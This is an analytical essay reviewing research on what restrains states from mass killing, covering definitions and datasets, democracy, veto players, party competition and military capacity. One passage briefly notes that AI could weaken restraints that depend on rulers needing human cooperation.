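# What has restrained governments from mass killing, and which of those restraints AI could weaken

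## What counts as mass killing by a state, and what counts as a check on it?

Mass killing is the intentional killing of large numbers of unarmed people, and governments have been responsible for much of it. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) counts nearly 50 campaigns of genocide or political mass murder between the Second World War and the start of this century. These campaigns killed at least 12 million civilians and perhaps 22 million, more than all the wars of the same period.

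Most governments in most years do not commit mass killing, although many have enough armed men to do it. Political scientists and economists have studied possible restraints, including elections, legislatures and courts that can block a ruler, a free press, armed forces split into rival organisations, soldiers who may refuse an order, and a treasury that depends on people's work and taxes. To test any of these, researchers need a list of mass killings, but the existing lists use different criteria for what to include.

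### Definitions, and the lists built on them

The UN Genocide Convention of 1948 covers acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. It omits political groups because the Soviet Union and its allies rejected a draft that included them. Harff coined the word politicide for cases in which a regime sets out to destroy a group mainly because of its political opposition. She classes Iraq's Anfal campaign against the Kurds as a politicide because its targets were mostly rural supporters of two Kurdish parties, while many other Kurds served in the Iraqi army and civil service.

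Harff's list became the genocide and politicide data of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that US policymakers set up in 1994 as the State Failure Task Force. In *State Failure Problem Set*, Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019) set out the coding rules, which require evidence that the authorities were complicit, that the victims were unarmed civilians and that the campaign lasted six months or more. They call the six-month rule "to a degree arbitrary", but Harff's list includes Rwanda in 1994, where the killing took about 100 days. The rules set no minimum number of deaths. A few hundred can be enough if the group is small, and Harff counts the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran. The "authorities" may also be rebels who hold territory, so not every entry is the work of a state.

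The political scientist R. J. Rummel's term "democide" is much broader. It means any murder by a government, whether or not the killers were targeting a group, including deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines. Rummel first put the total from 1900 to the late 1980s at 169 million. He later raised it to 262 million, after increasing his figure for colonial rule and concluding that the Chinese famine of 1959–61 was an intended result of policy. Harff's list doesn't include that famine, and its only Chinese episode from those years is one in 1959 that killed 65,000 people. In an assessment of Rummel's work, Harff recalls criticising him for favouring the highest guesses, but she also thinks nobody can collect unimpeachable global data on this subject. She lowered her own initial estimate for Cambodia, 1.9 to 3 million, after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

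Other researchers define mass killing less by the intent to destroy a group and more by the number of deaths. According to Hoeffler's survey of the field, *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (2016), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay looked for wars in which a state killed more than 50,000 civilians. Valentino's later list, with Jay Ulfelder, lowered the threshold to 1,000 noncombatants killed from one group. That list sets no time limit, and Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues object in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (2020) that some of its episodes run for decades, such as Haiti's, which lasts from 1958 to 1986. Their dataset has a threshold of 25 deaths a year but requires evidence that the killers meant to destroy a group or make it fear for its survival. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024),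 a forecast by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, keeps the threshold of 1,000 deaths but requires them to occur within a year.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts one-sided violence, which *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or an organised group. The count excludes extrajudicial killings in custody, even if a government shot thousands of prisoners. This is a serious gap for anyone studying what restrains states.

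| Dataset | Minimum deaths | Possible killers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democide (Rummel) | None stated | Governments, including de facto ones | 1900–1987 |
| Genocide and politicide (Task Force) | None; six months' duration | States and rival authorities | 1955–2018 |
| Mass killing in war (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay) | Over 50,000 | States | 1945–2000 |
| Intrastate mass killing (Early Warning Project) | 1,000 within a year | States and other armed groups | Model uses data from 1960 |
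| Targeted mass killing (Butcher and colleagues) | 25 a year | States and other armed groups | 1946–2017 |
| One-sided violence (Uppsala) | 25 a year for each killer | States and other armed groups | 1989–2025 |

Whether Angola's civil war counts as mass killing depends on the definition. The Task Force records genocide or politicide there from 1975 to 1994 and again from 1998 to 2002, on the ground that the government and the rebel movement UNITA both set out to destroy the other side's civilian support. Butcher and colleagues record no such episode. They found that most civilian deaths came from disease and starvation, and that retreating troops on both sides were as likely to kill their own ethnic group and supporters as anyone else's. Rummel's definition would count the murders regardless of whom the troops targeted, and Uppsala's rules would count them year by year, but only from 1989.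 Angola alone accounts for about 25 years of genocide or politicide in the Task Force's data, and a study using Butcher and colleagues' data would treat those years as having none.

### How often it happens

The Task Force's file holds 45 episodes of genocide or politicide between 1955 and 2018, spread over 289 case-years (one country in one calendar year of killing), or a little over six years per episode. The file is probably an undercount for recent years, since updating had ended by 2010, according to Marshall and colleagues. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, a separate collection of 43 mass atrocities, gives a similar length. Killings that ended as the perpetrators had planned lasted 3.9 years on average, and the rest lasted 7.3.

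In a given year, fewer countries begin a mass killing than have one under way. The Early Warning Project finds that about 1.4% of countries, or about two, see a new mass killing each year. The estimated risk is low even near the top of its ranking. India, in fourth place, had a 7.5% chance of a new episode before the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

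Nearly all mass killing happens in wartime. Hoeffler estimates that about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 occurred in periods of civil war. War makes mass killing more likely and also harder to count, because someone has to distinguish murdered civilians from fighters and from people caught in the crossfire. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg say this is especially hard where armies shell and bomb cities.

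The newest figures are in a June announcement, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). It gives about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, more than five times the 2024 number and the most since the Rwandan genocide. But the main cause was a paramilitary force's massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Governments killed roughly 8% of the victims, almost 5,900 people according to TRANSCEND's *Conflict Trends* (2026). In an interview on the website of the public radio station KETR (2026), Uppsala's Therese Pettersson singled out Syria's government for massacres on the coast and in the south, and Tanzania's for violence against protesters after the October election. The Tanzanian killings would not meet the Task Force's six-month test unless they were part of a longer campaign.

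### What rarity does to the statistics

Many studies of these data report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio is how many times higher those odds are when a given factor is present. In an invented example, mass killing begins in 5 of 1,000 country-years when a legislature can block the ruler and in 20 of 1,000 when it cannot. The odds are 5/995 and 20/980, and dividing the larger by the smaller gives an odds ratio of about 4.1.

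When events are this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the risks (here exactly 4), but the two differ more when events are common. Harff's study covers only periods of state failure, meaning civil war, revolution or regime collapse, and genocide or politicide began in 35 of her 126 cases. At rates like that, an odds ratio of 4 would raise a risk of 20% to 50%, which is only two and a half times as high.

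Two thousand observations sound like plenty, but the invented result rests on 25 of them. The usual 95% margin of error already runs from about 1.5 to 11. Now let another team read the same histories and decide that three of the 20 killings began under rulers whom the legislature could in fact have blocked. The odds ratio falls to about 2.2, with a margin from 0.9 to 5, and since 1 would mean no difference at all, the finding is no longer statistically significant. (Even these margins are too narrow, because successive years in one country are not independent observations.)

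The results of real studies have changed in the same way. Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned?* re-examined Harff's model, the best-known attempt to forecast genocide. For the cases that ended in genocide, Harff had measured conditions in the year before the genocide; for the others, she had measured them around the start of the instability. Hazlett measured every case in the year before the instability began. Two of the six warning signs, a previous genocide and a ruling elite drawn from one ethnic group, then lost what statistical support they had. Their p-values, the probability of seeing a pattern at least that strong by chance alone, rose from 0.09 to 0.47 and 0.41 respectively. Hazlett also showed that reading the model's estimates as the risk for the next year would predict about eight times too many genocides, because 28% of Harff's cases involved a genocide, but fewer than 3.5% of individual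 years of instability did.

Changing the list of killings can undermine a finding as much as changing the timing. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, showed that the choice between Rummel's data and Harff's can significantly alter the results. When Butcher and colleagues compared the starting dates of episodes in their data with the Task Force's, 24 matched, 147 appeared only in theirs and 18 only in the Task Force's. Higher national income was associated with fewer genocides in their data, but in the Task Force's the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. Findings that hold across datasets therefore deserve much more trust.

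Even a solid association may not be causal. Hoeffler speaks only of "correlates" of mass atrocities because few of the cross-country studies deal with reverse causation. Atrocities make a country poorer, for instance, and poverty may then raise the risk of more. Similarly, a ruler who already intends a massacre has reason to shut the newspapers and pack the courts beforehand, so the data would show weak institutions followed by killing even if the institutions could never have stopped it. Forecasts can be useful without identifying causes. About two in three of the countries that went on to suffer a new mass killing had been among the Early Warning Project's top 30, yet the project warns that acting on its risk factors would not necessarily prevent anything. Working out what would happen if a restraint disappeared does require knowing the cause, and researchers can sometimes get closer to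 it within a single country. One study of Rwanda that Hoeffler describes used rainfall, which made local roads impassable, and found less killing in the villages that armed groups had trouble reaching.

### Being forbidden and being unable

Some restraints on rulers forbid an action, while others prevent it in practice, as wet roads stopped some killers in Rwanda. A formal constraint is a rule or office, such as a court or legislature, that can legally block a ruler, just as a landlord may need a judge's order to evict a tenant. Dependence on cooperation is a ruler's need for other people to obey, work, pay or inform if orders are to have any effect. A restaurant owner who cannot find a cook for Christmas Day has the same kind of problem, because the restaurant can't open even though the law allows it.

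A state that collapses can lose both the institutions that could block mass killing and the bureaucracy needed to carry it out. Earlier scholars expected collapse to make genocide more likely, partly because those institutions disappear. *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered* argues instead that mass murder is a government policy like others, which someone has to plan and carry out, and that leaders whose bureaucracy has disintegrated have little means of doing so. It cites Lesotho in 1998 and the Solomon Islands in 2000–2002, where states failed without genocide following. That seems at odds with the 93% of atrocities that occur in civil wars, but they can both be true if war gives leaders a motive to kill and they still need a working state to do it.

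The two kinds of restraint also depend on each other. A court's ruling against a ruler has little effect unless police, clerks and soldiers act on it, so formal constraints get some of their force from the ruler's dependence on people. AI could reduce that dependence, because systems that can watch a population, process files or operate weapons could do work for which rulers have so far needed large numbers of willing people. The law could then lose force without being changed, because rulers would no longer need the people whose refusal to cooperate had given it force.

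## Do democracies kill fewer of their own people?

The best-known answer is Rummel's claim in *Power Kills* that "power kills, absolute power kills absolutely". He argues that the more freely a government can act on its rulers' wishes, the more people it murders at home and abroad, and that the way to prevent mass murder is to limit and divide power.

Rummel's main evidence was a count of democide. He gathered about 8,200 estimates of killings and war deaths from more than a thousand sources, worked out a low and a high figure for each of 219 regimes and groups, and settled on a number in between. His original total was almost 170 million dead, with a conceivable high of 360 million. The Soviet Union killed about 62 million of them, communist China 35 million and Nazi Germany 21 million, which together make up about 70% of the total.

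If Rummel leaned towards the highest guesses, as critics complain, that affects his overall death toll more than his comparison of regimes. When he added up the low and high estimates for each type of regime, the ranges did not overlap. Democracies had the lowest range, followed by authoritarian regimes and then totalitarian ones. Errors would have to be very large and uneven across regime types to reverse that order.

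A bigger problem is that these figures are sums, so a few governments with huge populations dominate them, and they aren't adjusted for how many people lived under each type of regime. Harff also objects that Rummel made a categorical claim about what is only a probability. She notes that Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number in the hundreds. She thinks power permits mass killing, and traces the largest death tolls to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. Rummel later raised his total, which also complicates the comparison between regimes, because 50 million of the added deaths occurred under colonial rule and several colonial powers had elected governments at home.

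Rummel (1995) tested his thesis statistically in *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder*, although Harff wrote that, as far as she knew, he had never done so. He concluded that more democratic regimes have less internal violence. The test concentrated on regimes that had committed democide, according to Hoeffler, so it is better evidence about how many people such regimes kill than about whether a regime starts killing.

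### Harff's model

Harff studied whether mass killings start. Among 126 episodes of state failure that began between 1955 and 1997, she compared the 35 that led to genocide or politicide with the 91 that did not. She limited the study to countries in crisis because comparing Rwanda with France or Canada would mostly show that stable countries rarely have genocides. She wanted to know why Rwanda's crisis led to genocide and Liberia's did not.

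She then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of genocide when the other factors stay the same. She tried many factors and kept six.

| Factor | Odds ratio | Risk of genocide or politicide with this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.50 | 9.0% |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | 3.39 | 9.0% |
| Low trade openness | 2.58 | 7.0% |
| Ruling elite from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | 6.9% |
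| Ideology that justifies persecuting or eliminating a group | 2.55 | 6.9% |
| Severe political upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.70 | 4.7% |

A failing state with none of the six factors has a 2.8% risk, which is odds of 0.028/0.972, or 0.029. Autocracy multiplies those odds by 3.5, to 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%. (Harff's text has the risk rising *by* 9 points, but her table and the arithmetic both show it rising *to* 9%.) All six factors together multiply the odds by about 340, to nearly 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 98%.

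The same odds ratio therefore has different practical effects in different countries. A failing state with a history of severe upheaval and little trade has an 11% risk, and autocracy raises it to 30%. In a country with all six factors, replacing the autocracy with a democracy would lower the risk only from 90% to about 74%. For a country with most of the other warning signs, Harff's model does not support her claim that even partial democratic institutions "all but eliminate" the danger that armed conflict will lead to genocide.

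The model also doesn't separate the two groups of cases very well. Harff treated any episode that scored above roughly 25% as a predicted genocide. This correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and 66 of the 91 controls, so the model was right 73% of the time. Someone who predicted "no genocide" every time would have been right 72% of the time, but would have missed every genocide. Of the 51 episodes the model flagged, 25 did not lead to genocide. Harff estimated the model from these same cases, so I expect it to do worse on new ones.

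The evidence for autocracy in particular is weaker than usual for a p-value of 0.03, because Harff tried several measures of democracy and reported the one that predicted best. A result chosen this way is more likely to be a fluke than one from a single test planned in advance.

A country's overall risk of genocide is the chance that the state fails multiplied by the chance that failure leads to genocide, and Harff's odds ratio of 3.5 covers only the second. Full democracies rarely fail, but Harff acknowledges that partial democracies, especially poor ones, fail substantially more often than autocracies. If a partial democracy were three times as likely to fail as an autocracy, that would cancel most of the advantage it has after failure.

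### Does a little democracy help?

Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, included countries at peace and went back to 1820. They compiled 163 episodes of mass killing by states, without setting a minimum number of deaths, and checked whether each country had one in each decade. For democracy they used a score from 0 to 10 from the Polity project, which rates how a country chooses its rulers, who can take part in politics and how far other institutions constrain the executive. (A definition of democracy that included not massacring people would make Rummel's thesis true by definition. Polity rates only procedures.)

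Over most of the scale, a higher democracy score had no detectable benefit after accounting for national income, though this doesn't prove there was none. Only countries that kept a perfect 10 for a whole decade had fewer mass killings, a difference of about 11 percentage points from an average of 17%. In the twentieth century alone, the top quarter of the scale as a whole did significantly better. That quarter accounts for 0.1% of the deaths in the data, though five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Germany make up 71% of the total.

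It is hard to tell whether democracy or wealth explains why democracies have fewer mass killings. Of the 210 country-decades in the top quarter for democracy, only 12 were in the poorer half of the world, and five of those 12 had a mass killing. Among the richest quarter of country-decades, about 6 of the 148 most democratic had one, compared with about 10 of the other 85. Democracy may therefore reduce the risk beyond what wealth does, but there is almost no evidence on the effect of full democracy in a poor country.

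Two flaws in the data probably make democracies look worse than they are. Free societies are more likely to record their own massacres, and the data omit Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Rwanda in 1994 because the figures on income or democracy were incomplete.

### Results that change with the data

Wayman and Tago found that regime type had a significant effect on when democide began, but not on when genocide and politicide began. They think autocracies, above all communist ones, are especially prone to killing people indiscriminately. Rummel's count of democide includes such killings, but Harff's count of genocide and politicide doesn't. If they are right, democracy protects people from being shot or starved at random more reliably than it protects a minority the government singles out. Harff did find that autocracy affected genocide and politicide, but only among states that were already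 failing.

Other researchers have found that upheaval matters more than the type of regime. Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) contradicts Rummel by arguing that political openings, such as wars and sudden changes of regime, predict genocide and politicide better than the concentration of power does. Civil war was the most consistent predictor. According to Hoeffler's survey, a later study by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, covering 1960 to 2007, found that the level of democracy was no longer a robust predictor of mass killing after accounting for civil war, income and killing in the previous year.

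I don't think this last result counts heavily against democracy. If democracy saves lives partly by preventing civil wars, or by preventing the first year of killing, then holding those things constant removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. A trial that compared only people who had already caught measles would make the vaccine look nearly useless. Such studies can show how much democracy helps once a war has begun, but the evidence that it helps at that stage is weaker. Hoeffler reports that Valentino and colleagues found only a small effect in 147 wars, using their threshold of 50,000 deaths. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that democracy was a more robust predictor of genocide than income, but that income was more robust when they looked only at civil wars.

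Butcher and colleagues repeated the comparison for 1946–2016 with newer regime data. The data divide regimes into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies (whose elections are not free and fair), electoral democracies, and liberal democracies (which also have strong legal limits on the government). The odds of a new episode of targeted killing by the government, defined as at least 25 deaths a year, were about a quarter as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies. Their table marks this difference as statistically significant, although they write that regime type was not significant for killing by governments.

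The same table gives liberal democracies a very large negative estimate with an even larger margin of error. Logistic regression produces numbers like that when the outcome never occurs in a category, so the "insignificant" result means that no liberal democracy in the data began a targeted mass killing. This is the most striking pattern in the table, but most liberal democracies are also rich and peaceful, so one would expect few killings there anyway.

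Elections without real competition brought no such benefit. On the list of state killings with at least 1,000 deaths, the odds of mass killing were about 1.7 times as high in electoral autocracies as in closed autocracies. When Butcher and colleagues also counted killings by rebels and other armed groups, the odds were nearly twice as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies. Armed groups were far more likely to begin killing in electoral democracies, and there is no obvious reason why elections that can restrain a government should also restrain its enemies. Some of the disagreement in this literature may come from datasets, including the Task Force's, that combine killings by governments with killings by armed groups.

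### Killing by elected governments

Easterly and colleagues found a positive correlation between democracy and mass killing in the nineteenth century (0.42) and a negative one in the twentieth (−0.16). In the nineteenth century, the more democratic states were conquering colonies and taking land from indigenous peoples. Harff cites Australia and the United States, where white majorities had democratic institutions but the prevailing ideologies excluded indigenous people from any moral obligation. Easterly and colleagues note that the victims of most massacres by democracies could not vote. Elections give rulers a reason to care about voters, but these victims had no say in whether the government stayed in office.

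Almost all the victims on Rummel's list of killings by democracies were foreigners. They include Filipinos during the American conquest, people in British camps during the Boer War, and civilians in German and Japanese cities during the Second World War. He argued that such killings support his thesis, because officials hid them from the public. British ministers, for example, told the House of Commons that bombers were attacking military targets when the policy was to hit workers' homes. Rummel's argument has some merit, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because any massacre by a democracy can become evidence that some part of its government had escaped control.

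Sri Lanka is the harder case, since the victims came from the country's Sinhalese majority and every adult could vote. The JVP, a Marxist movement, had launched its second uprising and by mid-1989 was close to military victory. The government had authorised death squads of soldiers and police in September 1988, and in July 1989 it gave the army a free hand. The squads targeted young people in the poor rural areas where the JVP had most of its support. By January 1990 they had destroyed the movement's leadership, and between 13,000 and 30,000 people were dead. Harff calls this one of the very rare recent cases of mass murder by a democratic state. The prospect of losing an election is a weak deterrent to a government that believes it is about to be overthrown, as Sri Lanka's did.

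Whether even Sri Lanka is an exception depends on who classifies its government. Butcher and colleagues' analysis of the Task Force's list shows no new genocide or politicide in either kind of democracy, so Sri Lanka in 1989 must either count as an autocracy in the newer regime data or be missing from it.

### When democracies break down

Two of the genocides that Harff's model missed were in Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972. The model classed both countries as democracies because it used conditions from the year before. Neither was still a democracy when the killing began, because Augusto Pinochet had overthrown Chile's elected government and Ferdinand Marcos had declared martial law in the Philippines.

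More recent work also suggests that the risk of mass killing rises when power changes hands. In *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, Chesler and Verdeja (2025) examined all countries from 1989 to 2017 for events that tend to come just before a government begins a mass killing. Successful coups and heavy battlefield losses were the strongest triggers, especially in unstable autocracies with weak rule of law. Peaceful protests did not systematically trigger mass killing, and violent protests had only a weak effect in autocracies.

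Moves towards democracy can also be dangerous. Harff holds that failed attempts to democratise contributed directly to the mass killings in Rwanda and Burundi. Causation may also run the other way, since *Genocide, Politicide, and the Prospects of Democratization since 1900* treats a government's past atrocities as a key influence on whether the country later becomes a democracy. If so, some of the gap in killing between democracies and autocracies reflects which countries manage to become democracies.

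Democratic breakdown has become more common. V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions around the world, counts 99 slides towards autocracy that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 64 of them in the last 30 years. In 2023, 28 such slides were under way, and 13 of the countries involved were no longer democracies. V-Dem describes the typical modern slide as gradual and outwardly legal. A country can therefore keep holding elections while losing other parts of a high democracy score, such as limits on the executive. Studies that use a single score cannot show which of those parts had been saving lives.

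## Is it the veto players, rather than elections, that restrain rulers?

An election lets voters punish a government after it has acted, but a legislature or a court may be able to stop it in advance. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone with that power a veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement a government needs to change policy. The US Senate is one because the constitution gives it a vote. A small party in a coalition can be one if the government would fall without it.

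How much veto players restrain a ruler depends on what they want as well as how many there are. A review of Tsebelis's book from the Independent Institute notes that the outcome depends partly on how far apart their preferences are, so two parties that want the same thing restrain a ruler no more than one would. Ganghof (2003) also points out that veto players block only what goes against their own interests. A parliament whose members fear or despise a minority may therefore not want to stop a ruler from killing that minority, even if it has the power to.

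### Turning vetoes into a score

*The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (Henisz 2000) turned the idea into a score between 0 and 1. Henisz wanted to know whether investors could trust a government not to change the rules, so the score measures how hard it is to change policy, whatever the policy is.

His model puts all policies on a line from 0 to 1. The current policy is a random point on the line, and so is each veto player's favourite policy. Everyone prefers policies closer to their own favourite. With a president and a single legislature there are three points, which can fall in six equally likely orders. In two of the six, the current policy lies between the two favourites. Any change would make one side worse off, so no change is possible and the constraint is 1. In the other four, both sides want to move policy in the same direction. If the points are a quarter of the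 line apart, which is their average spacing, both sides would accept any policy in a stretch half the length of the line, and the constraint is 1/2. The average over all six orders is (1 + 1 + 4 × 1/2)/6, or 2/3.

The same reasoning works for any number of veto players, n. The current policy lies to one side of all their favourite policies with probability 2/(n+1), and the range of policies they would all accept then covers 2/(n+2) of the line. Subtracting the product of these two fractions from 1 gives a score of 1 − 4/((n+1)(n+2)).

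| Veto players, including the ruler | Chance that no change is possible | Henisz's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 (0.67) |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4/5 (0.80) |
| 4 | 3/5 | 13/15 (0.87) |
| 5 | 2/3 | 19/21 (0.90) |

The first check on a ruler therefore adds far more to the score than any later one, partly because of a convention. The formula would give a ruler with no checks a score of 1/3, but Henisz sets it at 0 because nobody can stop such a ruler from getting what he wants. That choice accounts for half of the jump from 0 to 2/3. A rival World Bank index, described in *Measures of Political Risk* (2016), rises in equal steps instead.

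Henisz then adjusts the score for party politics. A legislature adds nothing if the president's party holds every seat. If the party has a smaller majority, the legislature's contribution grows with the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different parties. Guyana scored 0.24 in 1990, when the president's party held 42 of the 53 seats. A later election gave a new governing party a smaller majority, which raised the chance of picking members from different parties to 0.55 and the score to 0.55 × 2/3, or 0.37.

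The scores don't simply track how democratic a country is. Brazil scored 0.67 in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when generals ruled it, while India, with competitive elections, never averaged more than 0.40 in any five-year period before 1990. Brazil's score also points to a weakness in the index. Henisz (2005) acknowledges in the *POLCON_2005 Codebook* that the index leaves out the military's political role, and that a constitutional veto may pose no real threat to the government of the day.

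Henisz's measure of the courts is also weak. He had no yearly data on judicial independence for most countries, so he took each country's average law-and-order rating for 1985–90 and applied it to every year from 1960, except where Polity's data showed no real limits on the ruler. This version is therefore of little use for studying what happens when a ruler takes over the courts. The main index in the 2005 release leaves out courts and provincial governments.

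Any such index also poses a problem for studying killing, because vetoes protect the status quo and could make a massacre harder to stop once it is under way. Henisz concedes that checks and balances can lock in bad policies, though his examples are German labour law and Brazilian public finance. Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, uses "veto players" to mean warring parties whose agreement is needed for peace. He found a similar effect in civil wars, which were nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years with four such parties as with two, but this is no evidence against legislatures and courts.

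### Constraints and mass killing

Gates and Aydin (2006), in *Rulers as Mass Murderers*, used Henisz's index to separate the parts of democracy that a single score combines: how far people take part in politics, how openly leaders are selected, and how tightly other institutions constrain the ruler. They compared these parts using both Harff's and Rummel's cases of mass killing, with a logistic regression that allows some countries to have a persistently higher risk than others.

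Rulers who faced more constraints were less likely to kill civilians, while political participation and open selection of leaders were not associated with killing. If this is right, it would explain why elections do so little to prevent killing when nothing else limits the ruler.

The result for constraints seems more stable than the one for participation. Gates and Aydin (2008), in *From Repression to Genocide*, report that a 2007 version of the analysis also found constraints effective, but found that mass participation made killing more likely. Because the participation estimate shifts from no association to a harmful one between versions, it is a poor basis for calling participation either harmless or dangerous.

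The chapter that Aydin and Gates developed from the first paper lists Indonesia in 1965, China under Mao, Cambodia under Pol Pot and Guatemala in 1981–83 among the worst cases. Henisz gives all four countries a score of 0 for those years. But the median score across the 121 countries in his summary is also 0. Senegal, Bhutan and Oman scored 0 in every period from 1960 to 1994, and Jamaica scored 0 in the late 1980s, when one party held every seat in its parliament. A score of 0 is common among both governments that kill and those that don't, so it can't identify the dangerous ones by itself.

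Sri Lanka, whose elected government used death squads in 1988–90, fits the theory better. Henisz's score for the country fell from an average of 0.51 in the late 1960s to 0.20 by the late 1980s, because the president's party held about five-sixths of the seats in parliament for most of the 1980s. Sri Lanka still had elections, but its legislature had lost much of its independence from the president.

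### Armies under constrained and unconstrained rulers

A government needs armed forces to protect people, and it can use the same forces to kill them. Colaresi and Carey (2008), in *To Kill or to Protect*, think this is why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether military strength makes genocide more likely. They expected unconstrained leaders to turn their forces on civilians to stay in power, and constrained leaders to use them for protection. In state failures like those Harff studied, they found that the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide depended on how constrained the ruler was.

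Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* (Chae 2025) gives a detailed example. Chae studied 60 governments fighting 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. For each year of each government's conflict with a rebel group, he recorded whether the government had deliberately killed at least 25 civilians, which it had in about 35% of cases. His measure of military capacity combines the number of troops, total spending and spending per soldier.

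Chae found no effect of military capacity when he assumed it was the same for every country. He then let the effect vary with the country's Polity score, rescaled from 0 (full autocracy) to 1 (full democracy). In that model, the effect of capacity on the logarithm of the odds of killing is 16.2 − 21.8 × the rescaled score. The table shows what this means for a government whose military capacity rises by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

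| Democracy score | Effect of capacity on log odds | Odds of killing multiplied by | Change in probability of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 5.8 | +28 points |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 | +10 points |
| 1 | −5.6 | 0.5 | −9 points |

A stronger army is associated with much more killing in autocracies and somewhat less killing in full democracies. The two patterns roughly cancel when averaged, which is why the simpler model showed no association.

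In the same equation, a full democracy has less than a twentieth of a full autocracy's odds of killing when the army is one standard deviation stronger than average, but about four times the autocracy's odds when the army is one standard deviation weaker than average. The second figure should be treated with caution, because the model allows the effect of democracy to change only in a straight line as army strength changes. It does fit Chae's argument that weak armies kill partly because commanders can't supply or control their troops.

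Chae attributes the difference between regimes to the political damage that rulers suffer from voters and veto players if they kill. But he used Polity's overall score, so his results can't show which of the two matters. They support Colaresi and Carey's claim that the danger from an army depends on the political system around it, but give weaker support to the view that it is veto players who restrain rulers.

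How much a ruler stands to lose by killing also depends on who the victims are. A standard deviation more military capacity raised the probability of killing by 16 percentage points where the rebels came from an ethnic group shut out of power, and lowered it by 6 where no excluded group was involved. Chae's example is again Sri Lanka, in 2009, when it was fighting Tamil rebels and spending about $151,000 per soldier, compared with $2,000 in Somalia. According to the US State Department, shelling near an area the government had declared safe killed or wounded 430 Tamil civilians on 9 and 10 May alone. An excluded group has few votes and few veto players willing to act for it, so institutions that protect the rest of the population may do little for the people most at risk.

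### Party competition and the courts

Other research attributes restraint mainly to competition between parties. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues compared each part of the Polity score with governments' records on political imprisonment, torture and murder between 1976 and 2001. They measured these abuses on the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1, where they are rare, to 5, where terror extends to the whole population.

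Their averages let us compare countries with full constraints on the ruler, full multiparty competition, both, or neither. The numbers in brackets are country-years.

| | Without full party competition | With full party competition |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler not fully constrained | 3.00 (2,049) | about 1.95 (72) |
| Ruler fully constrained | 2.77 (270) | 1.51 (382) |

Constraints on rulers without political competition are associated with a small improvement, and competition without constraints with a much larger one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a leader who may soon lose office to a rival has little to gain from persecuting that rival's supporters, since the rival could retaliate.

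Partial constraints seem to achieve almost nothing. Countries on the second-highest of Polity's seven levels of executive constraint averaged 3.11, slightly worse than the 3.05 of countries on the lowest, and the average fell to 2.03 only at the top level. Easterly and colleagues found a similar threshold for mass killing. Henisz built his index on nearly the opposite assumption, that the first veto matters most. Both can be right if many of the vetoes in partly constrained countries exist in law but not in practice.

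The case for competition also has problems. Polity labels its lower levels of party competition with terms such as "repression" and "suppression", so a government that jails its opponents scores badly on both competition and political terror. Part of the relationship between the two is therefore true by definition. Full competition also tends to develop last. Polity's records contain 2,016 country-years in which it existed alongside full constraints and open, elected leadership, and only 66 in which it existed without any of them. It may be little more than a sign of a mature democracy, which would also explain why the 72 country-years in the table look so good.

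The regressions in *Thinking Inside the Box* give more support than the averages do to the idea that veto players restrain rulers. They control for war, population and earlier abuses, and compare institutions in one year with abuses five years later. Full constraints and full competition were both associated with less abuse. When the regressions left out income, the result for constraints was statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the result for competition narrowly missed it. When they included income, both results were significant and the estimate for competition was larger.

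Fully elected leadership, by contrast, was associated with more abuse when constraints and competition were missing. Most examples were in Latin America, but they also included Thailand and Ghana. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gates and Aydin that holding elections isn't enough. Their disagreement about participation may also be smaller than it looks, because a one-party state can have very high turnout and no competition.

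Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, doubted that statistical significance was the right test for any of these claims, because with enough data a factor can be significant and still be almost useless for predicting which governments are abusive. They started with a model that used only a country's income and population, then added the factors that other researchers considered important, one after another, to see whether the predictions improved (*Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice*, Political Violence at a Glance, 2014).

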